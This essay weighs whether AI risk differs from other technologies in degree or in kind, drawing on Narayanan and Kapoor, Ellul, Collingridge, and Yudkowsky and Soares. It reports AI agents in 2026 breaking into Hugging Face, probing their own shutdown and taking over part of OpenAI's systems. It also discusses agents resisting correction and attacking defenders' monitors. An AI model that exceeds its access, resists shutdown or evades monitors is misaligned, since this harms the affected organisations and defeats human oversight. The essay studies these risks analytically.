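The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the difference is one of degree. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. Even a very capable trading agent cannot lose a company's money until someone gives it access to an account. People can decide how much access to grant and can later withdraw it.

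"AI as Normal Technology" expects organisations to grant AI systems access step by step. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory. The paper uses this example to answer the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them.

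Narayanan and Kapoor also want most safeguards to be outside the model, because the model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email could be an advertisement or part of a fraud. An email filter, a bank's payment checks and a well-trained employee have a better chance of catching the fraud, whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

Some researchers call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might turn out to be zero and that research could reveal this. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed which. A speculative risk may still be large, and the uncertainty is a reason to study it further and to prefer policies that would help whether or not it proves real.

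An incident in the summer of 2026 challenged this view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any customer had adopted the main model involved. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI, as opposed to using it. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a field such as hacking, because they had not accounted enough for how uneven its abilities are.

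They argued that the break-in was mainly a security failure, which known methods of control would have prevented. They still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, and would rather prepare for particular dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They think extra money would do more good if spent on control than on alignment. But they also wrote that security for AI agents is unsolved, and that people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in it. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

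This is more cautious than their 2025 argument that keeping control would need neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They still treat AI as different only in degree, since they call for more and better safeguards. However, their earlier argument relied on organisations being careful out of self-interest, and the concession about basic precautions weakens that part of it.

Another criticism concerns the separation of intelligence from power. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that they may be roughly right about the job market but expects these two predictions to fail. The predictions matter because a persuasive enough agent would not have to wait for anyone to decide on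 the merits to give it access.

### Technology that nobody steers

A much older tradition holds that people never controlled technology. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that modern societies adopt whatever method is most efficient, in factories, offices and government. In his view, firms and countries have no real choice, because any that decline a more efficient method will fall behind those that adopt it. He also thought that technical progress sustains itself, because each new method creates problems and opportunities that call for more methods.

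The American political theorist Langdon Winner took up the theme in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He thought that people mostly drift into using new technologies and then adjust their aims to suit them. A school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests may come to value what such tests can measure. For Ellul and Winner, asking when people will lose control of AI overlooks an earlier and larger loss of control over technology in general.

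Their account fits parts of the AI industry well. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had told top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time. The executives could put the schedule first without wanting a break-in or even thinking one likely.

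But societies sometimes refuse an efficient technology. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that accidents at nuclear power plants hurt people nearby and provoked a backlash that badly held back the industry in many countries. Governments also agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Both cases are hard to explain with Ellul's theory. The theory is also about a society's political control over technology, which is different from an operator's control over an agent. A society could steer AI badly even if every agent obeyed its operator. The two kinds of control overlap when competition leads a company to remove the people who check its agents' work.

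David Collingridge gave a more practical account in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology when it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. When the evidence of harm became overwhelming, engines and refineries had been designed around leaded petrol, and the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021. Collingridge concluded that people should worry less about predicting harm and more about keeping their decisions easy to reverse.

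AI that changes itself makes this dilemma worse, because people may learn little about the next version from years of experience with the current one. But AI is in one way easier to correct than leaded petrol. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can replace it for every customer within a day, unless it has published the weights. Collingridge's advice would favour keeping old versions, avoiding dependence on a single model, and thinking hard before doing anything irreversible.

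### Whether capable systems will oppose correction

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, training a system to succeed also trains it to act as though it wants things. A chess program protects its queen because doing so helps it win, and it doesn't need a fear of losing pieces to do this. An agent that can finish a long task only if it keeps running would have a similar reason to avoid being stopped. Developers also can't be sure which aims their training has produced. Evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but people also came to want other things, such as ice cream.

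Kraus replies that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, try some clever test cases and change course. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers will get far with agents that pursue a single score over a long period, and expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. They treat deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine the inside of a system they suspect of it.

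The incidents of 2026 have not settled whether this is a new kind of problem. After OpenAI admitted its role in July, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the word "rogue". She thought that people were confusing autonomy with faulty reward functions on an assigned task, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She may well be right about the cause, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect faulty rewards to be one source of opposition, and a safeguard has to withstand an agent's behaviour whatever caused it.

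Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, point to agents that investigated "their own mortality" that summer. Learning what ends a run could be a first step towards preventing it, but it is not the same as resisting shutdown. METR found that the agents mostly cared about how OpenAI would grade them.

Better evidence would come from a series of increasingly capable models that developers had trained in similar ways. Researchers could tell each model plainly that people may stop it, then give it tasks that it can finish only by interfering with attempts to stop it. If interference became more common as capability rose, despite training against it, that would strongly support Yudkowsky and Soares. If it became rarer, that would support the engineering view, provided that the models had not simply recognised that they were being tested.

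The two results would not be equally strong evidence, however. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect good behaviour from a system that knows it cannot win, as they do from Bob in the town. To change their minds, researchers would probably have to identify what inside a model makes it accept correction, show that removing it makes the model resist, and explain why it should survive as the model becomes more capable. Nobody has done this yet.

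### Whether small failures warn of large ones

Narayanan and Kapoor think the summer of 2026 supports their expectation that AI risks will grow gradually. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely. Some alignment researchers had predicted something similar. In comments quoted in replies to Yudkowsky's essay, Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers chances to learn. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes the reviewer Collier, who reasons that if progress is continuous, people will have more than one chance.

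*The Loss of Control Playbook* plots 12 failure scenarios by severity and duration, and divides them into "deviation", "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. If Collier is right, people should see plenty of deviations and some bounded cases, and fix their causes, before they face a strict one.

Yudkowsky answers that gradual change can still be too fast for people to adapt. France built the Maginot Line of forts using real lessons from the First World War. The forts would have served it well in that war, but the next one was not similar enough. In 1940 the German army came through the forested Ardennes, where there were no forts. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion arriving after another, but the French could not redesign their defences between one battalion and the next.

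Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not need a sharp line between AI that is safe to study and AI that could take over. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* and Kraus both criticize them for assuming one, and the book does tend to describe the change as sudden. But one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay restated the argument as an ordinary control problem, in which people lose when a system drifts off course faster than they can correct it. In that version, the disagreement is about how fast the system drifts and how fast people can correct it, and neither side has measured these rates.

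Noticing a fault and repairing it are separate steps. If small failures reveal 90% of the serious faults in a model, and developers repair 90% of those, about 19% of the faults remain, and somebody had already noticed roughly half of those remaining. OpenAI was weaker at acting on the evidence than at noticing problems. Kraus found it implausible that nobody in Yudkowsky and Soares's takeover story tests the AI properly or suspects it of causing a disaster. Events have only partly supported his view. Hugging Face quickly recognised its attackers as AI agents, but OpenAI had continued its tests after repeated warnings.

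Even a well-studied failure may be only partly understood. Patel (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* that METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face but not the later group of agents that took over part of OpenAI's systems. Patel considers the later group more concerning.

Fermi used smaller piles to predict how the final one would behave, and developers could use a similar method to test how much they can learn from small failures. Before training a new model, they would publish which failures they expected, how often, and which fixes from earlier models they expected to keep working. If these predictions were accurate over several generations, including some large jumps in ability, that would be good evidence that people can learn in time, while repeated surprises would be evidence against it.

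A long run of success would still leave some doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newton's mechanics makes very accurate predictions but fails near the speed of light. One of the few early hints was a tiny discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Developers who were serious about prediction would have to investigate small anomalies even when everything important seemed to work.

They would also need to agree beforehand on what they must do after a warning. The warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* are meant to help policymakers decide when to intervene. Without an agreement, people can argue after each incident that it was not yet serious enough to justify stopping.

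### Whether outside safeguards can keep pace

The case for outside safeguards has a good precedent in computer security. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also by Kapoor and Narayanan, describes how the first internet worms gave attackers an enormous advantage for a while. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested their programs automatically, built safer browsers and got better at distributing fixes, and governments did not respond by restricting computers.

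For years, tools such as fuzzers have also found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They ended up helping defenders more than attackers, because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect society to absorb AI in a similar way, though not smoothly, and they worry about schools, hospitals and power grids. They think restricting powerful models helps for only a few months, until open-weight models catch up. Defences against the later steps of an attack do not depend on where the attack comes from. For example, someone who learns from an AI how to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers can screen orders.

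In these precedents, however, people used tools that did not look for ways around the new defences by themselves. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, expects malicious people to deliberately deploy swarms of agents with advantages that the agents in July lacked. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that when a smarter and better organised party arrives, it usually rebuilds the environment to suit itself, and formal checks on its power stop mattering.

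That pattern has exceptions. Shareholders keep some control over managers who know far more about the business than they do, because auditors and courts do not answer to those managers. The comparison suggests that outside safeguards need to stay independent of the AI they restrain. That independence is becoming harder to maintain as AI reviews code, monitors other agents and helps design the defences.

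Safeguards also need people willing to maintain them. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. The company had just said that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in one of its models. The report comes through a group that campaigns against superintelligence, but Kapoor and Narayanan are hardly more hopeful about government. They admit that their approach depends on passing laws and on funding and coordinating agencies, and that the United States is bad at this ordinary work. Their argument that outside safeguards can keep pace is good, but they give much weaker reasons to expect that this will happen.

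Realistic exercises could test the stronger claim. With each new generation of models, researchers would measure how long an agent takes to get from its first foothold to serious damage, and how long a well-equipped defender using the best available AI takes to notice and contain it. In July the agents gained wide access to Hugging Face in under 13 hours, and the company took about two days to lock them all out. If both times halved with every generation, defenders would improve at the same rate as the agents but still be too slow each time. To catch up, they would have to become almost four times as fast relative to the agents.

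If ordinary defenders fell behind but well-funded ones caught up, the problem would be one of degree, and more money and effort would solve it. The case for a difference in kind would be much stronger if even the best defenders fell further behind with each generation. The exercises would also have to let the attacking agents target the defenders' own AI, because a defence that works only while its monitors are left alone has not been tested against a real opponent.
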